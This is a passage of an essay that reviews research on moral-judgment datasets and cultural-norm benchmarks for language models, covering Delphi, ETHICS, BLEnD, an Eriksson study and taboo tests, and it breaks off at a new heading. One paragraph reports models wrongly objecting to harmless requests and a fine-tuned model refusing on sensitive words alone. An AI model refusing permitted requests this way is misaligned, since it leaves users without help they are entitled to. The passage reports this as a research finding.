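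Other workers then labelled the rules. They marked whether a rule concerned morality, social norms, advice or the way things are, whether the act was legal where they lived, and how much cultural pressure they felt about it. They also had to record how good or bad the rule's writer judged the act to be, even if they disagreed. They could express doubt by estimating how many people would agree with the rule.

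This method treats unusual opinions better than a majority vote does. If one worker had written "it's okay to eat dog", the labeller would have left "okay" in place and guessed that few people would agree. But labellers were asked what portion of "people" would agree, without being told which people. Whiting and Watts's survey has the same gap. A labeller in Ohio might reasonably choose the option for beliefs that 5 to 25% of people hold. The opinion would then look eccentric, held by a few people everywhere, even if most people in Society B shared it.

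The labellers' backgrounds affected these guesses. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, and found that women expected slightly more agreement than men, as did people in cities compared with people in rural areas. The public version of the dataset omits the workers' backgrounds, so its users cannot check this. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' gender, age and income.

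A dataset can lose further detail when other people reuse it. *TrustGPT* (2023), a test of language models, reduces the judgments in Social Chemistry 101 to "good", "okay" and "bad", and counts both "it's wrong" and "it's rude" as "bad". A moral objection to eating dog then has the same label as a complaint about chewing loudly.

### Only what everyone agrees on

Another way to deal with disagreement is to exclude it from the data. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples that measures how well language models predict widespread moral judgments. For the part on everyday morality, workers wrote pairs of short scenarios, and in one of each pair the narrator did something clearly wrong. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment, had several other workers relabel each scenario,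 and threw out those with low agreement. They added longer stories from Reddit only if at least 100 people had voted and 95% of them agreed.

The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. In another part of the test, where a model ranks experiences by how pleasant they are, the annotators had to judge from the viewpoint of a typical American.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the judgments held elsewhere by asking ten English-speaking workers in India to relabel each short scenario about everyday morality. The majority answer in India matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. This is good evidence that people in different countries agree about the scenarios in the test, but much weaker evidence that they agree about morality in general, because the scenarios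 had already passed a filter designed to remove disputes. The Indian labels were also majority votes, so a vegetarian minority's objections would disappear unless about half the ten workers shared them.

The researchers tested a model on "I kicked my dog", which it classed as wrong with 99.7% confidence. Shweder's informants in Bhubaneswar would have agreed. They also objected to a widow eating fish, but a North American worker asked for an example of something clearly wrong is very unlikely to think of a widow eating fish.

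Filtering out disagreement also makes it hard for a model to learn what disagreement looks like. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split almost evenly, and tested whether three models could tell them from clear-cut ones. The models scored between 56% and 69%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%. Under the same voting rules, the question about dogs in the example above would belong to neither collection, because 78% of annotators took one side, which falls between the cutoffs for disputed and clear-cut stories.

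ETHICS was meant to measure what a model knew about ethics, and its creators considered it too small to teach the subject. They also wrote that it would be better if it covered the values of more communities. Within about a year, however, other researchers had made it part of a training set.

### One answer for everybody

That training set was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments that its creators called a moral textbook for machines. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used it to train Delphi, a model that gives short verdicts on descriptions of everyday acts. Delphi's verdicts changed sensibly with the circumstances. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

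Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the time. A judgment counted as correct if it matched those of the kind of people who had supplied the Norm Bank's judgments. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined who these people were. The Norm Bank combined five earlier datasets, including ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, and another of the five took its material from Social Chemistry 101. All five drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. Where the datasets gave information about their annotators, most were white and lived in North America. Delphi's creators decided whether its own answers were acceptable by asking three crowdworkers about each one and taking a majority vote.

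In an earlier version of their paper, which Talat and colleagues quote, Delphi's creators acknowledged that the judgments mainly reflected English-speaking cultures in the United States. But they called the data diverse because they had gathered it "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Talat and colleagues replied that collecting data this way is not evidence of diversity. A developer who hires people without regard to background gets whoever happens to use the hiring platform, which is how the developer in the example got 80 people from Society A.

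They also objected that the textbook mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first answer is medical advice, and the second is a religious rule for members of one church. A dinner host would need to treat the two guests differently, but Delphi's answers don't show why.

Talat and colleagues object most deeply to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907, the British scientist Francis Galton reported that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight and people's errors cancelled out. Talat and colleagues argue that moral disagreements are not errors around a true value, and that the majority can be wrong. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most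 people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those people's judgments could learn the prejudice as common sense.

Delphi's creators described it as a model of what people judge to be right, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a machine that answers "it's wrong" is passing judgment whatever its makers intend. They added that the two aims need different data, since an accurate description of people's opinions should include their contradictions and a single set of moral verdicts should be consistent.

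This criticism is convincing about the form of Delphi's answers, which take the form "it's wrong" instead of a description such as "most of our American annotators object to this." The contradictions are easier to deal with than Talat and colleagues suggest, at least in a description, because the same act can be unacceptable in Society A and acceptable in Society B. The two judgments seem to conflict only when the names of the societies are left out.

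Jiang and colleagues partly reply to this in their revised paper. They present Delphi as half of a method taken from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics should draw on both people's judgments and general principles. Researchers would collect the opinions of a wide variety of people, then use principles of justice to overrule popular beliefs that conflict with them. They admit that Delphi does only the first step, and that it is inconsistent and biased. They also argue that a model without such training is no more neutral, since GPT-3 had learned prejudices from the web. The revised paper includes an appendix on the annotators' demographics, information that Talat and colleagues had found missing from the original.

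Principles of justice could remove the prejudice against Roma people from the textbook. They are less helpful with dogs, because neither society's rule is clearly unjust to anybody. A vegetarian might say that both societies are unjust to animals, but that would not settle which animals a host may serve. Talat and colleagues would prefer AI researchers to build safeguards that, like seat belts, protect people without any moral reasoning. That would suit many programs, but an assistant that plans a dinner has to choose which animals to serve.

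*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses the Norm Bank and ETHICS datasets, although it warns of the Norm Bank's "demographic imprint".

### Keeping the society with the answer

Since 2023, several projects have tried to store each judgment with information about where it applies or who made it. They usually rely on a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture such as country or language.

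NormBank (2023), by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting such as a restaurant, the roles of the people there, and other conditions such as their age or the country. Changing one condition can reverse the judgment, so an act can be normal for a customer and unexpected for a waiter. Ziems and colleagues found that language models could help extend the collection to new situations. This format could store both societies' rules about dog meat without contradiction. However, it records a difference between countries only if an annotator thinks to mention the country, and people rarely notice that a rule is local until they have met someone who breaks it. Annotators can also name a country they have never lived in, and the entry then describes a foreigner's idea of its customs.

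Weiyan Shi and colleagues looked for people who had noticed such differences. For CultureBank (2024), they used language models to extract about 12,000 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. Each entry records a group, a practice and how far commenters agreed about it. A model fine-tuned on these entries did better on two other tests of cultural knowledge. But people post about customs that surprise them, so dog meat probably gets far more comments than rice. The measure of agreement also covers only people who joined the discussion, who may be mostly tourists.

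Another approach is to record who each rater is. In the PRISM project (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI model, and had them rate answers during 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. Because each rating is linked to a profile, other researchers can regroup the raters and see whose preferences a result depends on. Kirk and colleagues used the linked data to show that developers need to choose carefully who provides their ratings.

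With such profiles, the developer in the example could recover the difference between the two societies, but the estimate for Society B would still be rough. If 18 of 20 annotators accept eating dog, the true share in their society could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. PRISM has the same problem. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and many countries have far fewer because Britain and the United States supplied large samples. The conversations were also in English, which excludes most people in many of those countries.

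Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed fewer countries but many more people for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They used representative samples from the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy, and found that the 15,000 respondents' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Better recruitment alone cannot capture this variation, because the two answers that annotators compare are often very similar. For example, if both answers are dinner menus containing beef, a Hindu annotator who objects to beef can only pick the one she dislikes less, and the developer records this as a preference for beef.

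The researchers therefore had models write sets of answers that expressed different values, and found that training methods learned people's varied preferences significantly better from such sets. They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from annotators in the same five countries.

Five countries leave out most of the world, including China, Vietnam and South Korea, where some people do eat dog. Even within the five, country is a crude proxy for shared norms. An Indian sample combines Hindus who will not eat beef with Muslims and Christians who may, much as the pool of 100 annotators combined two societies. Community Alignment records which country each preference came from, but the usual method of training on preferences doesn't require that information. If a developer fits one scoring model to all the comparisons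 without country labels, the assistant will again learn to please whichever group supplied the most comparisons.

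## What models know about norms in different societies

A model trained on pooled judgments may still have learned that societies disagree. Web pages often name the country they describe, so a model that calls eating dog unacceptable when the user names no country might still answer correctly about Vietnam. Researchers can test this by asking a model to estimate how people in a named society judge something, then comparing the estimate with a survey of those people.

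### Eating at a funeral

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports this comparison for 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The human ratings came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 25,422 people rated how appropriate it is to do each of 15 things, such as arguing, crying, flirting or using a mobile phone, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a library, a job interview or a bus. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

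Eating is one of the survey's 15 behaviours, and the settings include funerals and libraries, but the questions do not specify the food. A model could therefore predict exactly where people in Karachi think it is acceptable to eat, yet fail to predict their views on eating pork.

The researchers asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario, and to estimate their average rating. The companies that make these models have since released newer models.

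A model can be wrong about cultural differences in two ways. Suppose four societies rate eating on a bus at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two models estimate these ratings.

| Society | Survey | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| S | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The first model puts the societies in the correct order and spaces them in proportion, but it makes every difference half its real size. The second model has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong societies. A traveller who relied on the first model would underestimate how much people in Society P mind eating on the bus, while one who relied on the second would eat on the bus in the two societies where people object.

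Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the differences with a ratio they call compression:

standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. A ratio below 1 means the model makes societies look more alike than they are. The correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, again across societies, measures the pattern. Either measure can be perfect while the other is poor, since the first model in the example has a compression of 0.5 and a correlation of 1, and the second has a compression of 1 and a correlation of −0.8.

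The four real models did badly on both measures. The table gives averages over all scenarios, along with a third measure, the correlation within each society across its 150 scenarios.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

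Chance errors in the survey explain little of this. After the researchers corrected for them, compression was still between 0.47 and 0.54. When the researchers also allowed for inconsistency in the models' answers, the correlations across societies rose to between 0.26 and 0.40. Because of both compression and weak correlation, when a society rated a behaviour one point more acceptable than the average society did, a model's estimate for that society typically rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

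The last column of the table shows why a model can still seem well informed. People almost everywhere think that laughing suits a party better than a funeral, and the models' ratings reflect this. A model that gave the world average for every society would also do well within each one, even though its compression would be zero. Within a society, the models' ratings were more spread out than the survey's, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers.

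Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the personal ratings of 82% of its respondents were, and the other three models' estimates were closer than those of roughly half. These percentages ranged from 2% in one society to 99% in another. The respondents were at a disadvantage because they were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average.

An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), found a similar compression in broad values. Models placed all countries close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

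### Kissing, swearing and talking

How well the models distinguished societies depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Apart from kissing, flirting and swearing, every behaviour, including eating, scored 0.33 or below.

The survey also asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. The more often they chose "vulgar", rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better GPT-5 distinguished the societies on that behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues publicly registered this as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held for all of them. The partial correlation was between 0.48 and 0.54 after controlling for how much societies differ about each behaviour, so larger differences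 don't fully explain the pattern.

The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so models have more to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models may have learned more about food taboos than about ordinary mealtimes, although much of what they have learned about taboos may come from outsiders.

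Estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. The correlation between a society's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index and the size of a model's errors ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. But the norms of developed societies were closer to the average of all the others, and their ratings varied more from one scenario to the next. Models tended to make smaller errors for any society with these two features. After the researchers allowed for both, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did. A model could therefore do fairly well on a rich country without any special knowledge of it.

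### Naming the society, changing the language

The main test was in English, but the survey participants had answered in local languages, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' compression ratios moved 22% to 69% of the way to a perfect ratio of 1.

Some of that gain may not be real, because the language of a question can change how a model uses the rating scale, whichever society the question is about. To check, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Asking about each society in its own language produced extra differences between the societies. In two of the models, these extra differences matched the survey better than the differences found in English, but in the other two they did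 not.

The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was cleaner because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in either English or Arabic. An assistant that inferred its users' norms from their use of Arabic would have to treat Algerian and Saudi users alike, and these models did little better when given the country's name.

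The researchers also tested each model without specifying a society, to find its default profile of norms. In three of the four models, this profile was closest to the one the same model gave for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the one for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and Britain were also among the nearest.

The models' defaults still differed from what Americans think. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies' actual survey results by closeness to each default profile, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The defaults reflected the models' picture of the United States, which is inaccurate in places. An American who never mentions where she lives could therefore also receive advice based on norms she does not share.

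### Fork or chopsticks

The same default had appeared in an early test about food. *FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested seven small language models on 184 questions about eating utensils, tipping and other dining customs, mainly in the United States, China, India and Japan. Each question had two answers, one of which fitted the United States. One question asked when people drink soup during a meal. The American answer was "before the main dish" and the Chinese answer was "after the main dish". Some versions named a country, some only hinted at one, for example by mentioning a Cantonese soup, and others gave no clue.

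When a question gave no clue to the country, six of the seven models chose the American answer more often than not, and one chose it 90% of the time. That model correctly answered every question that named the United States. When the question named another country, it was right only 23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was usually giving the American answer even though the question ruled it out. These models were far weaker than today's assistants, and FORK is now mostly of historical interest. Palta and Rudinger also cautioned that their questions could reveal a bias but not rule one out.

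*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. The researchers collected 500 questions about daily life, 105 of them about food, such as what preschool children commonly have as a snack. Usually five people from each place answered each question, and the researchers then put the questions to 16 models. The models averaged 79% for the United States, in English, and 12% for Ethiopia, in Amharic.

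The models did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. GPT-4 had the highest scores, but when asked about food in West Java, it frequently answered "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, whatever the question. Reviewers judged 48% of a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes.

High scores on food tests can also be misleading. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), which uses images as well as text, leading models scored 94 to 97% on standard multiple-choice questions but only 38 to 56% when they had to identify the sub-region a dish came from.

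*The Anthropology of Food* (Riabi, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reviews 21 studies of food in language technology, including FORK and BLEnD. It classifies 18 of them as treating food as an "artifact", with facts to get right about dishes and recipes, and only three as using food as a "lens" on something else, such as identity or history. Anthropologists such as Douglas and Fischler wanted to know what people express by refusing a food, whereas a typical test question is which country a dish comes from.

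A study they review, by Lavrouk and colleagues, found that models attribute too many dishes to Russia when the question is in Russian. This fits the doubts about local languages in the Eriksson study. A user in Tbilisi who writes in Russian may get answers that are more centered on Russia but no more accurate.

Riabi and colleagues also tried the second approach. They measured the probability that two small open models assigned to about 3,500 foods as familiar or convenient choices in 170 countries, then grouped the countries with similar results. Within a continent, the odds that two countries fell into the same group were roughly three times as high if they had shared a coloniser. There were few links between groups, even though delivery companies reported that pizza was a staple in India and the United Arab Emirates and that butter chicken and biryani were popular in North America. Riabi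 and colleagues concluded that the models reflect historical ties better than current eating habits.

The evidence is better for history than for the present. The researchers linked two countries only if each was among the other's ten closest matches, which limits the number of links between groups regardless of what the models know. The delivery data covered seven countries, and people may order food that they rarely cook.

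Food tests, like the volunteers' contributions to Open Mind Common Sense, mostly cover what people eat and how they eat it, and seldom what they refuse. The multiple-choice version of BLEnD excludes any question that an annotator in one of the countries marked as not applicable to their culture. A question about which wine people serve to guests might well be excluded because an annotator in Iran or Algeria marked it that way. Yet a host planning a dinner there would most need to know that many guests do not drink wine.

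### One country, one answer

Nearly all these tests use a country or region as a proxy for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% defined cultures by nationality. Many of the papers' authors had doubts about their proxy, and 28% of the papers specifically acknowledged that it was too coarse to capture variation within a group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as "partial windows" on a culture and warns that a test may appear cross-cultural while covering only a small part of it.

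Palta and Rudinger asked two people each from the United States, China and India to check FORK. The two Americans agreed on every question, but the two Indians agreed on only 76% because tipping customs vary across India. The two people from China said that some of the customs were followed in other parts of China but not in their own regions.

The multiple-choice version of the BLEnD benchmark counts only the most popular answer to each question as correct, though on average 63% of annotators gave that answer. A model can therefore get full marks without knowing that more than a third of local people would have answered differently. The short-answer version accepts any answer an annotator gave, which is fairer to minorities, but it gives a model the same credit for naming one person's unusual breakfast as for naming what most people eat.

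In the Eriksson study, models give an average rating on a scale instead of choosing between right and wrong, so they can show that people in one society mind a behaviour slightly and people in another mind it a great deal. But an average hides disagreement within a society. If a similar survey found an average of zero for eating beef in India, everyone might be indifferent, or half might consider it extremely appropriate and half extremely inappropriate. A host could safely serve beef only in the first case.

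Zhou and colleagues make a more radical objection to extracting cultural facts from online discussion, the method used to build CultureBank. The extracted facts are usually claims that a belief or practice is widely accepted in a certain group. They argue that such methods can learn only stereotypes, because they record what people associate with a group. For example, some Americans say "pop" for a fizzy drink, and other Americans know this as something Midwesterners say. This association is real cultural knowledge, but it is about the Midwest's reputation.

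This is a good reason to distrust what a model has learned from discussions of dog meat, but not everything it can learn from text. A reputation can be accurate, and researchers can check this with a survey. GPT-5 must have learned about kissing largely from what people write, and its estimates still matched a good part of the differences the survey found.

Another objection is that questionnaires and quizzes test trivia instead of how people apply norms in ordinary life. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) instead used the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. They asked both a version of GPT-4 and people from those countries to write down the social norms in each plot. Other people from the same countries then rated the results.

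The model's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, though slightly less accurate for China, but they were less specific to the culture. This resembles another form of compression, because a rule that holds almost everywhere is seldom wrong but doesn't show how Iran differs from India. The raters also found the model's norms less stereotypical than the human ones. But when the researchers reversed the task and asked the model how far people from a given country would agree with a norm, its answers showed stereotypes that a test using only the first task would have missed.

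Norms also change, but most tests are fixed sets of questions and answers. Eriksson and colleagues could examine how well models track change because 26 of their societies had taken part in a similar survey about twenty years earlier. They asked the models to estimate each rating at both times. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of the scenarios. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have scored 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. A model that tracks changes in food norms equally poorly could easily give a user in Seoul an outdated account of how people there feel about eating dog.

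### When the format changes the answer

A model's answers can also depend on how researchers lay out the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions for which they had survey answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes should not matter, but they often moved a model's answers further than the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Two researchers using different formats might therefore disagree about whether a model's answers are closer to those of people in Japan or Brazil.

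Forcing a model to choose between two options can produce a preference that disappears when it is offered a neutral one. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues re-examined this result and found a ranking of countries when they also left out the neutral option, but when they included one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A test that forced a model to say whether beef or pork is more acceptable in a country could produce a preference in the same way, even if people there readily eat both.

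They also questioned whether researchers can generalise from a few topics. They had models answer a standard questionnaire about values for 65 countries, which covers six dimensions of culture. When they grouped the countries by only one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of the human answers. What a model knows about flirting, or even about eating on buses, may therefore not reliably predict what it knows about pork.

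Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country would. On average, the models' answers differed more from human answers than different countries' answers differed from one another. Even with the better of two prompts, the gap between models and humans was nearly twice the gap between countries. Part of this may be because a model has to pick one option, while a population's average usually falls between options.

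Eriksson and colleagues meet several of these objections. They asked models to estimate other people's ratings, which can be checked against the survey, instead of asking for the models' own preferences. Khan and colleagues had recommended preregistration to prevent selective reporting, and Eriksson and colleagues registered their predictions about compression and vulgarity before querying three of the four models. They also tried a more direct question and a scale from 0 to 100. On the 30 scenarios used for this check, compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 in every model and format, and no correlation across societies exceeded 0.33. They did not test the changes that Khan and colleagues had found to matter, which were reversing the scale and replacing its numbers with words.

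Individual estimates were less stable than these averages. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about "university students" instead of "people", its new estimates for a typical scenario correlated at only 0.73 with the old ones, although students and the full sample had given almost identical ratings. Its accuracy hardly changed. So small changes in wording have little effect on the finding that models underestimate cultural differences, but they can considerably change what a model tells a user about one custom in one country.

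On average, students made up 70% of a society's sample, and no sample was nationally representative. The society averages still agreed fairly well with representative surveys on related values, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, so bad sampling is unlikely to have produced the whole result. It may well have distorted the ratings for particular societies, though.

The study still relies on country, which is a weak proxy for culture. It also measures the estimates a model gives when asked, and the model may not apply those estimates when planning a dinner. It also cannot show how accurately models estimate attitudes toward food taboos. To test that, researchers would have to ask people in many societies about eating particular animals and compare their answers with the models' estimates, preferably separately for each religious group.

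## Whether models act on the cultural knowledge they have

An assistant may answer correctly that hosts in Karachi rarely serve wine, then plan a dinner there with wine at every course. To plan the dinner well, it needs to know the norm, notice that it applies to a request that mentions neither alcohol nor religion, and change the menu accordingly. It also needs to reject false information, such as a travel article pasted in by the user that gets the local custom wrong. Most tests of cultural knowledge, including the Eriksson study, measure only whether the assistant knows the norm, because they use direct questions about norms.

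### When the question supplies the rule

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, made an early attempt to separate knowing a norm from applying it. They took rules of etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and used GPT-4 to turn them into 2,633 short situations with no clues to the country. In one, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model being tested had to classify the behavior in each situation as socially acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

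The researchers gave the models either the rule itself (avoid eating with the left hand), only the country (India), or the country with a general value such as hygiene. Models given the rule needed no knowledge of India, yet even the best scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. With only the country and the value, the models scored below 60% and people above 90%. The models were also better at recognising acceptable behaviour than unacceptable behaviour. For food taboos, missing unacceptable behaviour is the more harmful error, since a host mainly needs to know what would offend.

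These scores are out of date because the 2024 version of the paper, by Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, lists models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and an early GPT-4. But later researchers kept the idea of presenting one situation with different amounts of context.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used the same website to build CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. People there don't usually open gifts on receiving them, so the host should set it aside. Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) either chose between two courses of action or wrote their own advice. Two other language models judged whether the written advice matched the norm and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

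When the prompt named the country, the three models chose the right action in 76 to 87% of scenarios but wrote matching advice in 58 to 75%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because guessing between two options would earn 50%, while written advice that only partly matched the norm earned nothing. Even so, a multiple-choice score exaggerates how often a user would get suitable advice.

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points better than the rest. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points. When the prompt gave both the country and the norm, 93 to 96% of the advice matched the norm. These models therefore act on a stated norm fairly easily, but have more trouble when they must recall the norm themselves and recognise that it matters.

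### Noticing that a norm applies

*NORMCRAFT* (2026) points out that having cultural knowledge doesn't settle which norms apply to a situation. In one of its examples, a request for advice about sunscreen may also involve expectations about clothing. Someone can know both the science of sunburn and the local dress code without connecting them.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, using 2,021 taboos they collected from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful, and the Tu, an ethnic group there, do not eat horses, mules or donkeys. For each taboo, the researchers wrote direct questions about whether the act was acceptable and "trap" questions that led towards the act without mentioning the taboo. In a trap question, a user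 might ask for a donkey stew recipe for a Tu guest.

GPT-4o-mini showed knowledge of the taboo but still broke it in 64 to 76% of cases, depending on the language of the question. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the range was 49 to 63%. The researchers designed the questions to provoke such failures, so these figures don't estimate how often models give offence in ordinary use. Both models are also well behind today's best. Still, the results show that a model can correctly answer questions about a taboo and yet overlook it when responding to a practical request. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) similarly found almost no correlation between models' cultural knowledge and how respectful their answers were.

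A developer could eliminate these mistakes by making a model refuse anything that might offend anybody, but the model would then be useless to people without the taboo. He and colleagues therefore also asked about harmless cases, such as giving a green hat to somebody in Saudi Arabia. Models wrongly objected to 9% to 48% of these. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on trap questions, its violations fell from 67.5% to 22%, but its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69%. It had begun to react to sensitive words regardless of the culture. Adding training questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, reduced this problem.

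Users also give clues about themselves without stating where they come from. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use clues such as a French phone number or a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. It uses 4,992 conversations built around ten countries. Most end with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows, and the model has to answer in units that suit the user. Answers about units are easier to score than answers about etiquette because a country usually has one official system of units.

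After one clue, models could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the instructions told them to answer in line with the user's background. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the country, but smaller models still did worse.

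That remedy would help less with food. Someone with a French phone number almost certainly wants degrees Celsius, but an assistant can't tell from a Karachi phone number whether its owner eats bacon. Miao and colleagues chose units partly because they are relatively safe to adapt, and warn that too much personalisation can perpetuate stereotypes. They also found that a model's defaults can come from different places. When models guessed a country without clues, they most often guessed the United States, but their default units were mostly metric.

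Models can also fail to apply their cultural knowledge to a picture. In *CulturalMenuBench*, models that did very well on standard questions about dishes often could not tell which Chinese regional cuisine a photographed dish belonged to. Giving three of the models the dish's name instead of the photograph raised their scores by 7 to 18 points, to between 67% and 70%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the photograph added only a point or two.

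The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot use it when shown an image. The photographs may also contain too little information. Models correctly placed 78% of Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chili oil, but only 19% of dishes from Anhui, whose braised ham and bamboo shoots look less distinctive. The majority answer of a group of people was right only 69% of the time. In either case, an assistant may be unable to use everything it has learned about a dish when a guest sends it a photograph of her plate. The test also covers only where dishes come from and doesn't address who may eat them.

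### Two offers of a drink

In the Persian etiquette called taarof, people make offers, refuse them and insist, often without meaning quite what they say. An employee in an Iranian office whose boss offers her coffee should therefore politely decline at first. But taarof doesn't apply if she brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive. He should accept, because a refusal could seem disrespectful. A model therefore needs to know when Iranians refuse offers out of politeness, as well as that they do.

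Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-plays of this kind for *We Politely Insist* (2025). Taarof was appropriate in about 70% of them. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios and expected responses. The researchers then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama trained on Persian text.

In scenarios that called for taarof, the models behaved as expected 34 to 42% of the time. In the others, where directness was better, they did so 76 to 93% of the time. The researchers gave a sample of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. Where taarof was appropriate, native Persian speakers behaved as expected 81.8% of the time, people of Persian heritage 60%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. The native speakers' score shows that even people who grew up with a norm do not all follow it in the same way.

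Asking in Persian instead of English raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Since the scenarios were the same, the models must have had knowledge that they didn't use in English, even though the English versions said that the scene took place in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran hardly affected the larger models' scores. The gain from using Persian was much bigger than the gain from local languages that Eriksson and colleagues found, perhaps because taarof consists largely of set phrases, which are more likely in a Persian conversation.

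Responses that were polite by general standards often broke Persian norms. A program for detecting politeness classified 84.5% of the Llama 3 responses as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Many of the others graciously accepted offers that the speaker should first have refused. An assistant will seldom receive such offers itself, but it may well draft a reply to an invitation or advise someone who is about to visit an Iranian family.

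### Believing a false norm

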